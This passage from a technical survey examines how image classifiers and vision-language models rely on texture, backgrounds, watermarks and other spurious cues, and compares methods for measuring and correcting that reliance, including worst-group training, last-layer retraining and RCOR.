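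The model leaves out how patches exchange information, and it averages each feature over the whole picture. The apple's circuit therefore shows that greenness and roundness both contributed to the answer, but not whether the network linked them to the same object.

### The cat with elephant skin

A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the network used. Results from BagNet, the design that uses only small patches of a picture, gave reason to suspect the fur. Even with patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, its top five answers included the right class for 70.0 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. An ordinary network of similar design reached 92.9 percent.

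Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. This proved little about texture, because networks often fail on pictures unlike their training data. The researchers then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of a different one. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

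This is called the cue-conflict test, and its result is a number called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9 percent and ResNet-50 one of 22.1 percent. Three other convolutional networks scored between 17 and 43 percent.

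Geirhos and colleagues also showed that the network's design did not force it to rely on texture. They repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures. Its shape bias was 81 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for the standard network, so texture had been a useful cue. A network trained on both collections and then fine-tuned on the ordinary photographs reached 76.7 percent.

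### Vision-language models on the same test

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the test to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. When the models had to choose from a list of labels, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent, averaging 61.6. These scores are far above ResNet-50's but still far below people's. The models included GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which newer systems have long since replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

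Most of the improvement seems to come from the vision network, not from the language model. A CLIP network that many of these systems use for vision has a shape bias of about 60 percent by itself. Gavrikov and colleagues compared the shape bias of 11 models with that of their own vision networks and found a significant difference in only four, two higher and two lower. The language model can still affect whether shape or texture decides the answer. By changing only the wording of the instructions, the researchers moved the shape bias between 49 and 72 percent with little effect on accuracy. The vision network must therefore pass on information about both shape and texture.

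### What the test measures

Critics argue that the test's pictures favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so there is more of it to detect. The textures also contain pieces of shape. For objects such as bottles, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many bottles side by side as the "texture", so a network that recognised the outline of a bottle's neck would count as relying on texture. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have led them towards shape.

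The shape bias score also doesn't reflect how accurate a network is, and it depends on which answers are available. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that names 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures correctly has the same shape bias as one that names 80 and 20 percent. They found that convolutional networks named the shape in only 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent when all 1,000 classes were available as answers. When only the test's own categories were available, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. These averages give a shape bias of 16 percent with all 1,000 classes and 40 percent with the restricted set, for the same networks and pictures.

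Burgert and colleagues therefore replaced the conflict with a test of what happens when a cue is weakened. They cut each picture into a grid of 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 squares and shuffled the squares, which disrupts the overall shape in the first case and local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel, in the second. To weaken texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges. Twenty people and 12 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that some of them kept:

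| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older ResNet-50 relied on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. The second conclusion is well supported, because the two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design. The first is less certain, because the researchers measured that smoothing left about 52 percent of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18 percent of the shape. A network could depend heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. Shuffling also creates false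 edges between the squares, which may themselves interfere with recognition.

How much networks rely on texture also depends on what the pictures show. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on satellite pictures lost much more accuracy when the pictures were smoothed than those trained on everyday photographs, probably because fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns. Networks trained on medical pictures often depended more on colour.

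Kim and colleagues took another approach and showed each cue by itself. Their pictures contain only the shape of objects such as clocks and hourglasses, or only the texture of things such as strawberries and brain coral. People agreed about these pictures much more than about the cue-conflict ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the old test. Networks get a separate score for each cue:

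$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the right answer in the network's ranking of all classes for picture $i$. A right answer in second place counts as 0.5 and one in hundredth place as 0.01. The standard ResNet-50 relied on the two cues almost equally, with texture making up 0.49 of its total sensitivity, although the cue-conflict test had put its preference for texture at 0.77. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, those more sensitive to both cues tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs. All six of the larger networks that Kim and colleagues tested, three versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and three of DINOv2, preferred shape.

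This test shows what a network can recognise from shape or texture alone, which may differ from what it uses when a photograph contains both. The result also depends on the choice of objects, since easier textures would make every network seem to rely more on texture. Older networks clearly rely on small-scale detail more than people do, and many newer ones rely on it less. How much of that detail counts as texture depends largely on whether features such as a bottle's neck are classed as texture or shape.

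### The same answers for different reasons

People and networks can give the same answer for every ordinary photograph while relying on different properties of the image. Geirhos and colleagues built their test from photographs that all four networks had named correctly, and the difference between networks and people became obvious only when shape and texture conflicted.

People and networks can also give the same answer for different reasons when they judge which objects are alike. Suppose a person and a network each have to pick the odd one out of a cherry, a tomato and a fire engine. Both pick the fire engine, the person because it isn't food and the network because it isn't round. The difference in their reasons shows only when it leads to different answers. Given a cherry, a red billiard ball and a banana, the person picks the ball and the network picks the banana.

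*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared, on a larger scale, the properties that people and networks use to represent objects. Earlier research had found a set of dimensions that underlie people's judgements of how alike objects are. Some are visual, such as colour or roundness, and others are semantic, such as whether something is food. The study extracted comparable dimensions from networks, again both visual and semantic. Many were easy to interpret and seemed to match human ones well, but semantic dimensions dominated in people and visual ones in networks. A direct comparison also showed that the networks' dimensions only approximated the human ones and tracked their properties less consistently. For example, a dimension that seems to represent food might also respond to a red ball. The networks can thus sort objects by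 meaning largely because objects of the same kind tend to look alike, and they are likely to make mistakes when they don't.

CLIP's figures in the table above are within about three points of people's in every column. This is better evidence that CLIP and people recognise objects for similar reasons than agreement on ordinary photographs, because the alterations target particular cues. But two observers can lose the same share of their accuracy while getting entirely different pictures wrong.

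Comparisons with brain scans also show only small differences between the networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched features from six networks with activity in the visual areas of eight people looking at photographs. Average similarity ranged from 0.198 for SAM, a network that outlines objects, to 0.233 for a CLIP transformer. The study did not measure judgements, which can differ even when activity is similar.

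### Features shared across models

If different networks used the same features, an auditor could label the features once and apply the labels to every network. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't allow this, because each has its own list of features. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) trains a single list of 8,192 features for DINOv2, CLIP's picture network and CLIP's text network. For each picture and its text, the method adds up the three networks' values for every feature and keeps the features with the highest totals for all three networks. Training also requires each network's features to reconstruct the other networks' activity.

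To check whether a feature means the same thing in two networks, the researchers counted the labels of the 50 pictures that activated it most in each. They then divided the sum of the smaller counts for each label by the sum of the larger ones. If one network's pictures show 40 cats and 10 dogs and the other's show 30 cats and 20 dogs, the overlap is (30 + 10) / (40 + 20) = 0.67. The average overlap was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for an earlier method, USAE.

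SPARC forces networks to share features, so its overlap score is not evidence that they developed the same features independently. When the researchers let each network select its own top features but kept the rest of the method, the overlap fell to 0.26. Reconstruction is a better guide to what the networks have in common. CLIP's image features explained 56 percent of the variance in DINOv2's activity, compared with 69 percent for DINOv2's own features. The 56 percent may overstate the similarity, because DINOv2's activity helped determine which features were active. SPARC provides a common vocabulary for comparing networks, but a shared label doesn't show that a feature plays the same role in both networks' decisions.

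### Learning from text or from pictures alone

CLIP and DINOv2 differ clearly in where in the picture their features are active. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected several vision networks to a language model whose features already had written labels. They trained the connection so that these features could describe the activity from each patch of an image. When a feature such as "cat" was among the most active, they checked whether the patch that activated it most lay inside the box people had drawn around the cat.

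With a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, this was true in 92.7 percent of cases for DINOv2 but only 20.1 percent for CLIP. I-JEPA, which also learns from pictures alone by predicting missing parts, reached 70.2 percent. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to training. CLIP's training compares one embedding of the whole picture with its text, so it doesn't matter which patch holds the information about the cat. DINOv2's training also rewards an accurate description of each part. The networks were also trained on different pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of text.

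Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, so this preference also doesn't require learning from text. The difference in how accurately CLIP and DINOv2 locate objects matters more to someone reading a map of a feature. If CLIP's "cat" feature is active over a patch of wall, the picture probably contains a cat, but the cat may be elsewhere in the picture. Kravets and colleagues found that CLIP located objects more accurately when paired with larger language models, though DINOv2 remained well ahead in every combination they tested.

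## How often do object recognisers rely on the wrong cue, and can that be corrected?

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs of waterbirds, such as ducks, and 1,000 of landbirds, such as wrens. 950 of the waterbirds are on water and 50 are on land, while 950 of the landbirds are on land and 50 are on water. A program that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it finds water, and "landbird" otherwise, labels 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures correctly, or 95 percent, but mislabels all 100 pictures in which a waterbird is on land or a landbird is on water.

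Researchers expose such a rule by splitting the collection into one group for each combination of class and cue (four here) and measuring accuracy in each group. The lowest result is called the worst-group accuracy, and it is zero for the program that looks only at the background.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting birds from one collection onto backgrounds from another. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 97.3 percent of new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0 percent for the combination of bird type and background where it did worst (its worst-group accuracy). It had learned something about the birds, since relying on the background alone would have scored zero in that group.

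The 60 percent figure is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 percent for a model of the same design with ordinary training on a corrected version of Waterbirds, and cites an earlier result of 80.8 percent. Both the corrections and the training settings may have contributed to the difference.

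Networks can also learn to rely on the background without training on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP, which correctly classified 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water but 70.1 percent on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1 percent on land and 90.5 percent on water.

### Planted cues

In Waterbirds, the researchers chose which cue would mislead and how often. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) does the same with two cues. Each picture in its UrbanCars dataset has a car in the middle, a background and an object to the car's right. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 percent of the urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95 percent have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds,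 such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions. The two cues vary independently, so both mislead in only 0.25 percent of the training pictures (0.05 × 0.05).

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 97.6 percent accurate on this mix. Its accuracy was 82.3 percent when only the background was misleading and 86.4 percent when only the object was. When both were misleading, the network usually followed them instead of the car, and its accuracy was 28.4 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

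A network's design also affects how readily it relies on a planted cue. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) put a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in a different place for each class. Accuracy on the test pictures was nearly perfect with the square and fell sharply without it. The drop was largest for transformers and smallest for convolutional networks. Larger training steps increased reliance on the square. The paper's abstract and results conflict on whether giving a transformer each patch's position increases or reduces this reliance, so only the broad ranking of designs is usable.

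### A watermark that means "carton"

Other cues get into a collection by accident. Li and colleagues noticed that many training pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone who works there. None of the carton pictures in the test set has one. ResNet-50 recognised only 48 percent of the cartons in the test set, compared with an accuracy of 76 percent over all classes.

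To test the suspicion, Li and colleagues laid a similar transparent watermark over every test picture and called the result ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The average probability it gave to "carton" across all pictures rose from 0.07 percent to about 7.6 percent. The new watermark used different text from the old ones, so the network was responding to the presence of a watermark and not to particular words.

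Across 19 combinations of network and training, the average loss of accuracy was 10.7 points. Three CLIP networks lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points and gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. ImageNet has about 50 test pictures per class, so a gain of 12 points is only about six pictures. The average probability that CLIP gave to "carton" also rose by no more than 0.03 points. Most of CLIP's loss on other pictures must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the writing covers part of the object.

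### Animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for natural cues in animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, compared a CLIP network's accuracy on each animal across backgrounds, and kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. For each animal, photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For polar bears, for example, the network's accuracy was 97.6 percent on snow (easy) and 70.9 percent on grass (hard).

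The network used to choose the groups scored 30.2 points lower on the hard pictures than on the easy ones. Part of that gap comes from the selection itself, because choosing the largest differences also picks up differences that arose by chance. Other CLIP networks give a fairer estimate, with gaps between 9.4 and 24.2 points. The gap was smaller for larger networks and for those with more carefully filtered training data, but more data alone did not reliably narrow it.

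Even those losses may not come from the background. Networks recognise flamingos less well in the sky than in water, but a flying flamingo also has a different shape from a standing one. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate these causes. They group the patches of a picture into clusters with similar embeddings, block the network's access to one cluster at a time, and record how far the similarity to the chosen label falls. If the clusters that most affect this similarity lie mainly outside the animal, they attribute the error to the background.

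The CLIP network tested misnamed 32.1 percent of the easy pictures and 46.6 percent of the hard ones. The background drove only 6.2 percent of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3 percent of those on hard ones. On these figures, it accounts for about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points separating the two error rates. Most errors were confusions between animals that look alike, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

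This sorting probably undercounts the effect of the background, because it puts each error in only one category. A network may look mainly at a pale bear and still depend on the snow to decide whether it is a polar bear or a brown one. But cropping results also suggest that the background doesn't explain the whole gap between pictures with common and rare backgrounds. Janouskova and colleagues gave SigLIP 2, a vision-language network from 2025, either the whole CounterAnimal picture or only a box around the animal. The gap was 9.5 points with the whole picture and 7.9 points with the box. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues the same for some CLIP networks.

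Changing only the background can still affect recognition a great deal. Agarwal and colleagues built the COVAR dataset by using an image generator to place objects from 33 classes in front of 20 backgrounds each, from beaches to kitchens. The CLIP network's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with almost no drop for some classes and a drop of more than 50 points for others. The generator may also have altered some of the objects, and some pairings, such as a swan in a kitchen, are rare in real photographs.

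### Misleading details in questions about pictures

Large vision-language models answer questions about images, so anything in the scene can be a misleading cue. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for such cues in the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model answers that it is raining. In another, a model answers that someone walking with ski poles is skiing.

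Yang and colleagues started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. GPT-4o got 11,225 of them wrong and, when asked, attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the team generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the case if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue. This left 124 types of spurious correlation.

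The last step is a weak filter, because 30 points is only three pictures out of ten. A model that is right half the time, whether or not the cue is present, would pass by luck about 13 percent of the time. If three such models made errors independently, at least one would pass in about a third of cases. So some of the 124 types may not be real, although the reviewers had already rejected most of the doubtful ones.

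Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, on the generated pictures with the cue, and on ordinary questions from the same sources. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
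| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3 percent is weak evidence, because the questions are ones it had already got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max, also among the 15 models, had helped to decide which questions to keep. The other 12 had no part in the selection but also did worse than guessing. A model that does worse than guessing must favour a particular wrong answer. However, the ordinary questions are an imperfect comparison, because they differ in more than the absence of a cue.

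Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1 percent to 41.9 percent, about the level of guessing.

### From test results to errors in use

None of these tests directly measures how often a system makes such mistakes in use. If a share $q$ of the pictures are exceptions, the overall error rate is

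$$e = (1-q)\,e_{\text{usual}} + q\,e_{\text{exception}}$$

A network that is wrong about 2 percent of usual pictures and 40 percent of exceptions has an overall error rate of 2.4 percent if one picture in a hundred is an exception, and 21 percent if half of them are. A test with planted cues can measure the two separate error rates well, but the researchers choose the share of exceptions, $q$, and how strong the cue is in training. A network that learns to follow a white square when it appears on every training picture might ignore the square if it appeared on only a few.

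Tests with natural cues, by contrast, give error rates that are too high to apply to ordinary pictures, because Wang and colleagues kept only the animals, and Yang and colleagues only the questions, on which a model had failed. Starting from errors also leaves out every case in which a cue led to the right answer. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass would go unnoticed until it was shown a cow on a beach.

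Reviewers confirmed a misleading cue in 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 errors, or 1.7 percent, but they saw only the errors that GPT-4o had attributed to one. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Agarwal and colleagues attributed 9.1 percent of a CLIP network's errors to the background. These figures are rough and come from different models and definitions, but both suggest that most errors on ordinary pictures have other causes. But misleading cues can be the main cause on pictures where the usual pairing of object and cue doesn't hold.

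The evidence is also older than the systems now in use. The newest models in SpuriVerse date from early 2025, and the watermark and UrbanCars results date from 2023 or before. SigLIP 2, a network from 2025, still does worse on animals in rare places, though mostly for reasons other than the background. These tests show which mistakes to look for in models released in 2026, but they don't measure how common those mistakes are.

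### Searching for cues that nobody suspected

All the tests so far need someone to suspect a cue or notice an error. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, describe a search that starts from correct answers as well. They take a transformer with 196 patch tokens per picture, remove one token at a time and record how far the output for the right class falls. If $z_k$ is this fall for token $k$, they compute

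$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}} z_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}} z_k}$$

where "inside" means inside a box that people have drawn around the object. If removing a patch of watermark lowers the output by 0.12 and no patch of the object lowers it by more than 0.06 (invented numbers), the result is 2. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. Because the method removes the token instead of covering it, it adds no black square that could itself confuse the network.

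Kang and colleagues applied this to three transformers with the same design but different training. On pictures that all three named correctly, the average was 0.64 for a network trained on labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of pictures. On pictures that at least one network got wrong, the averages were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. In their search, Kang and colleagues also found pictures whose most influential patches lay on a watermark.

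A high value doesn't always mean that a network relies on the wrong cue. "Space bar" was among the three worst classes for all three networks, but ImageNet's pictures of space bars look almost the same as its pictures of typewriter keyboards, and the box surrounds only the bar, so using the other keys is a sensible way to recognise the picture. The method can also miss large backgrounds, because if grass fills a hundred patches, removing one leaves 99 that still show grass. It is therefore better suited to small cues such as watermarks than to the meadow behind a cow.

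*From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP's internal features, which it found with sparse autoencoders. It estimated how much each feature normally contributes to the score for a class, then looked for features with an unusual contribution in pictures of other things that scored high for that class. After people reviewed the candidates, 57 cases of spurious correlation remained. Another 21 candidates involved writing in the picture, and most of the rest came from ambiguous or compound class names. The count of 57 depends on how many pictures and classes were examined, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP relies on the wrong cue, but it shows that such a search can find cues without a list of suspected ones.

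Disturbing a known cue shows how much a network relies on it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) gives examples in which adding noise to the region of a spurious cue lowered a CLIP network's accuracy on a class by 26 to 75 points, in one case from 67.7 percent to zero. The average effect may be smaller, because these examples were chosen to illustrate spurious cues and noise also makes a picture unusual in other ways.

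### Changing the data or the training goal

The most obvious correction is to rebalance the training data until the cue no longer predicts the answer. One way is to discard pictures until all groups are the same size. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 pictures, so this leaves 224 of 4,795. For UrbanCars, it leaves about one picture in a hundred.

Worst-group training keeps all the pictures and changes the goal. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which 56 exceptions among 4,795 pictures have little weight. Sagawa and colleagues instead look for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

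$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss for picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$. If the loss is 0.1 in three groups and 2.0 for waterbirds on land, training focuses on that last group until another has a higher loss.

On its own, this may not be enough. A large network can memorise all 4,795 training pictures, including the 56 exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the worst group gives the training nothing more to correct, but memorising 56 birds doesn't help with a new one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented memorisation, either by penalising large weights or by stopping the training early. These are the results on new Waterbirds pictures, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second:

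| Training | Ordinary goal | Worst-group goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

When networks were trained to minimise average error, preventing memorisation made them much less accurate on the exceptions. A network that can't fit every picture misclassifies the few that add least to the average error. Training it to minimise error on the worst-performing group prevents this, so it has to learn features that work for all the groups.

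### Changing a finished network

Retraining the whole network may be unnecessary if it already holds the right information but gives it the wrong weight. Suppose an embedding has one number for the bird ($b$ = 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background ($g$ = 1 for water, −1 for land), and the last layer computes $b + 3g$. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only that layer on balanced pictures. The layer might then compute $3b$, which gives the right answer. This method is quick, but it needs some data in which the cue doesn't predict the class, and it can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded.

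Researchers can also remove the cue from the network's activity. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides the training pictures into those with the cue and those without it, then sets to zero every feature whose average value is higher by at least a set amount when the cue is present. One version allows the other groups to lose up to four percent accuracy, because a feature that goes with water may also help to recognise a duck. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, switching off the graffiti feature and six others like it barely reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, but researchers had picked each feature by hand.

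All of these corrections depend on knowing the cue, and most also need training pictures in which the cue is misleading. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal photographs to build a training set with no such pictures. Each animal appears in training on only one background, for example one on snow and another on grass, and most of the test pictures swap the backgrounds. Rebalancing and worst-group training cannot help here, because the groups that would need more weight are empty. The network can do well on the test only if it can separate animal from background in some other way, such as by using what it learned from earlier pictures.

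### Why correcting one cue can strengthen another

In the UrbanCars dataset, the background and the object next to the car each predict the correct label 95 percent of the time. Balancing the pictures by background alone makes the background useless as a cue, but the object still predicts the label 95 percent of the time. Before this correction, a network that used both cues had little to gain from also learning the car's shape. Afterwards its loss is higher, and relying more on the object is an easier way to lower it than learning the shape.

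Li and colleagues tested this by giving each correction method the labels for one cue or for both. This table gives the accuracy of the resulting ResNet-50 networks on the original mix of pictures and on pictures where one or both cues mislead:

| Method and labelled cue | Original mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
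| Discarding pictures, background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Discarding pictures, object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Discarding pictures, both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Worst-group training, background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Worst-group training, object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Worst-group training, both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
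| Last-layer retraining, object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Last-layer retraining, both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When only one cue was labelled, every method made the network more robust to that cue and less robust to the other. In the most extreme example, discarding pictures until the object no longer predicted the type of car reduced accuracy with a misleading background from 82.3 to 32.9 percent. An auditor who tested only the labelled cue would have seen an improvement and missed this drop. When both cues were labelled, worst-group training raised accuracy on the rarest pictures to 75.2 percent but lowered accuracy on the original mix by six points.

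Methods that infer the labels have the same problem. One of them, JTT, trains a first network briefly, treats its errors as the exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second one. The first network relies mainly on the background after one pass through the data, but relies less on it and more on the object after a second pass. Stopping after one pass therefore reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object, while stopping after two did the reverse. CutMix, a routine technique that pastes pieces of training pictures into each other to improve accuracy, had a similar side effect, lowering accuracy with misleading backgrounds to 51.6 percent.

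The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, the watermark's effect on cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, a difference of only three pictures. Its effect on overall accuracy grew by only half a point.

In SpuriVerse, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 on generated pictures with misleading cues and tested it on types of cue it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 41.6 to 80.0 percent on the original questions but fell from 73.4 to 56.8 percent on ordinary ones. They conclude that the model learned to consider the whole scene, but it may partly have learned another shortcut, avoiding tempting answers, because the tempting answer was wrong in every new training question. Mixing ordinary questions into the training gave 71.2 percent accuracy on the original questions and 64.7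 percent on ordinary ones.

To correct reliance on the wrong cues, Li and colleagues train a separate last layer for each known cue, using pictures in which they have altered that cue. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy was 90.8 percent when both cues were misleading and 96.7 percent on the original mix of pictures. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone has to list the cues, and the network's reliance on an unlisted cue can increase unnoticed.

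### Keeping the background when it helps

All these corrections aim to suppress the background. Janouskova and colleagues object that this throws away useful evidence. If bushes hide half of a bear's face, the habitat may be the best clue to its species. They cite a study that trained one network on objects and another on backgrounds alone. The background network correctly classified nearly 75 percent of the pictures that the object network got wrong.

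Their alternative, called RCOR, recognises the object and the whole picture separately. A detector called OWLv2 draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a score $w$ for how much it looks like a complete object. The recognition network then names the contents of every box and, separately, the whole picture. RCOR picks the box with the highest product of $w$ and the network's confidence $p$, and uses its answer if

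$$w_{\text{box}}\;p_{\text{box}} > w_{\text{max}}\;p_{\text{whole}}$$

where $w_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score of any box in the picture. Otherwise it uses the answer for the whole picture. In one of their examples, CLIP called the contents of a box a plug with 46 percent confidence and the whole picture a car with 80 percent, and RCOR chose the car. In another, CLIP was 99 percent confident that a box held an apple and 89 percent confident that the whole picture showed a tennis ball, and RCOR chose the apple. It was right both times.

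These are results for SigLIP 2 without further training. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that mislead many networks, and Hard ImageNet consists of classes with a strong link between object and background:

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
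| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

Cropping to the object lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by five points, and combining the predictions from the crop and the whole picture recovered the loss. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from having two predictions. The result on Hard ImageNet was worse because the detector often chose the wrong object. When the researchers gave the detector the class to look for, the combination did better than the whole picture alone, but in practice nobody knows the class in advance.

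RCOR also relies on any shortcut that makes the network confident. Janouskova and colleagues trained a network on Spawrious, an artificial dataset in which each breed of dog has its own background in training and a different one in the test. The network's accuracy was 37.9 percent on whole pictures and 94.3 percent when they trained and tested it on the dogs alone. Combining the two gave 83.0 percent, because the network was sometimes more confident about the misleading background than about the dog. Using the object alone is therefore safer when backgrounds are likely to differ completely from those in training. But for fungi, which grow in particular surroundings, leaving out the background lowered the accuracy of BioCLIP, a species-recognition network, from 18.6 to 13.6 percent.

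## Which misleading cues affect the recognition of people, and who bears the errors?

A system can misidentify people for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. It may rely on a spurious cue, such as a red coat that two people share. The picture may be so blurred that even the right person gets a low score. Or the embedding may place members of some group so close together that two strangers get a high score even in sharp passport photographs. A change of clothes exposes reliance on the coat and a better camera removes the blur, but neither separates embeddings that lie too close together.

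### Clothing, glasses and make-up

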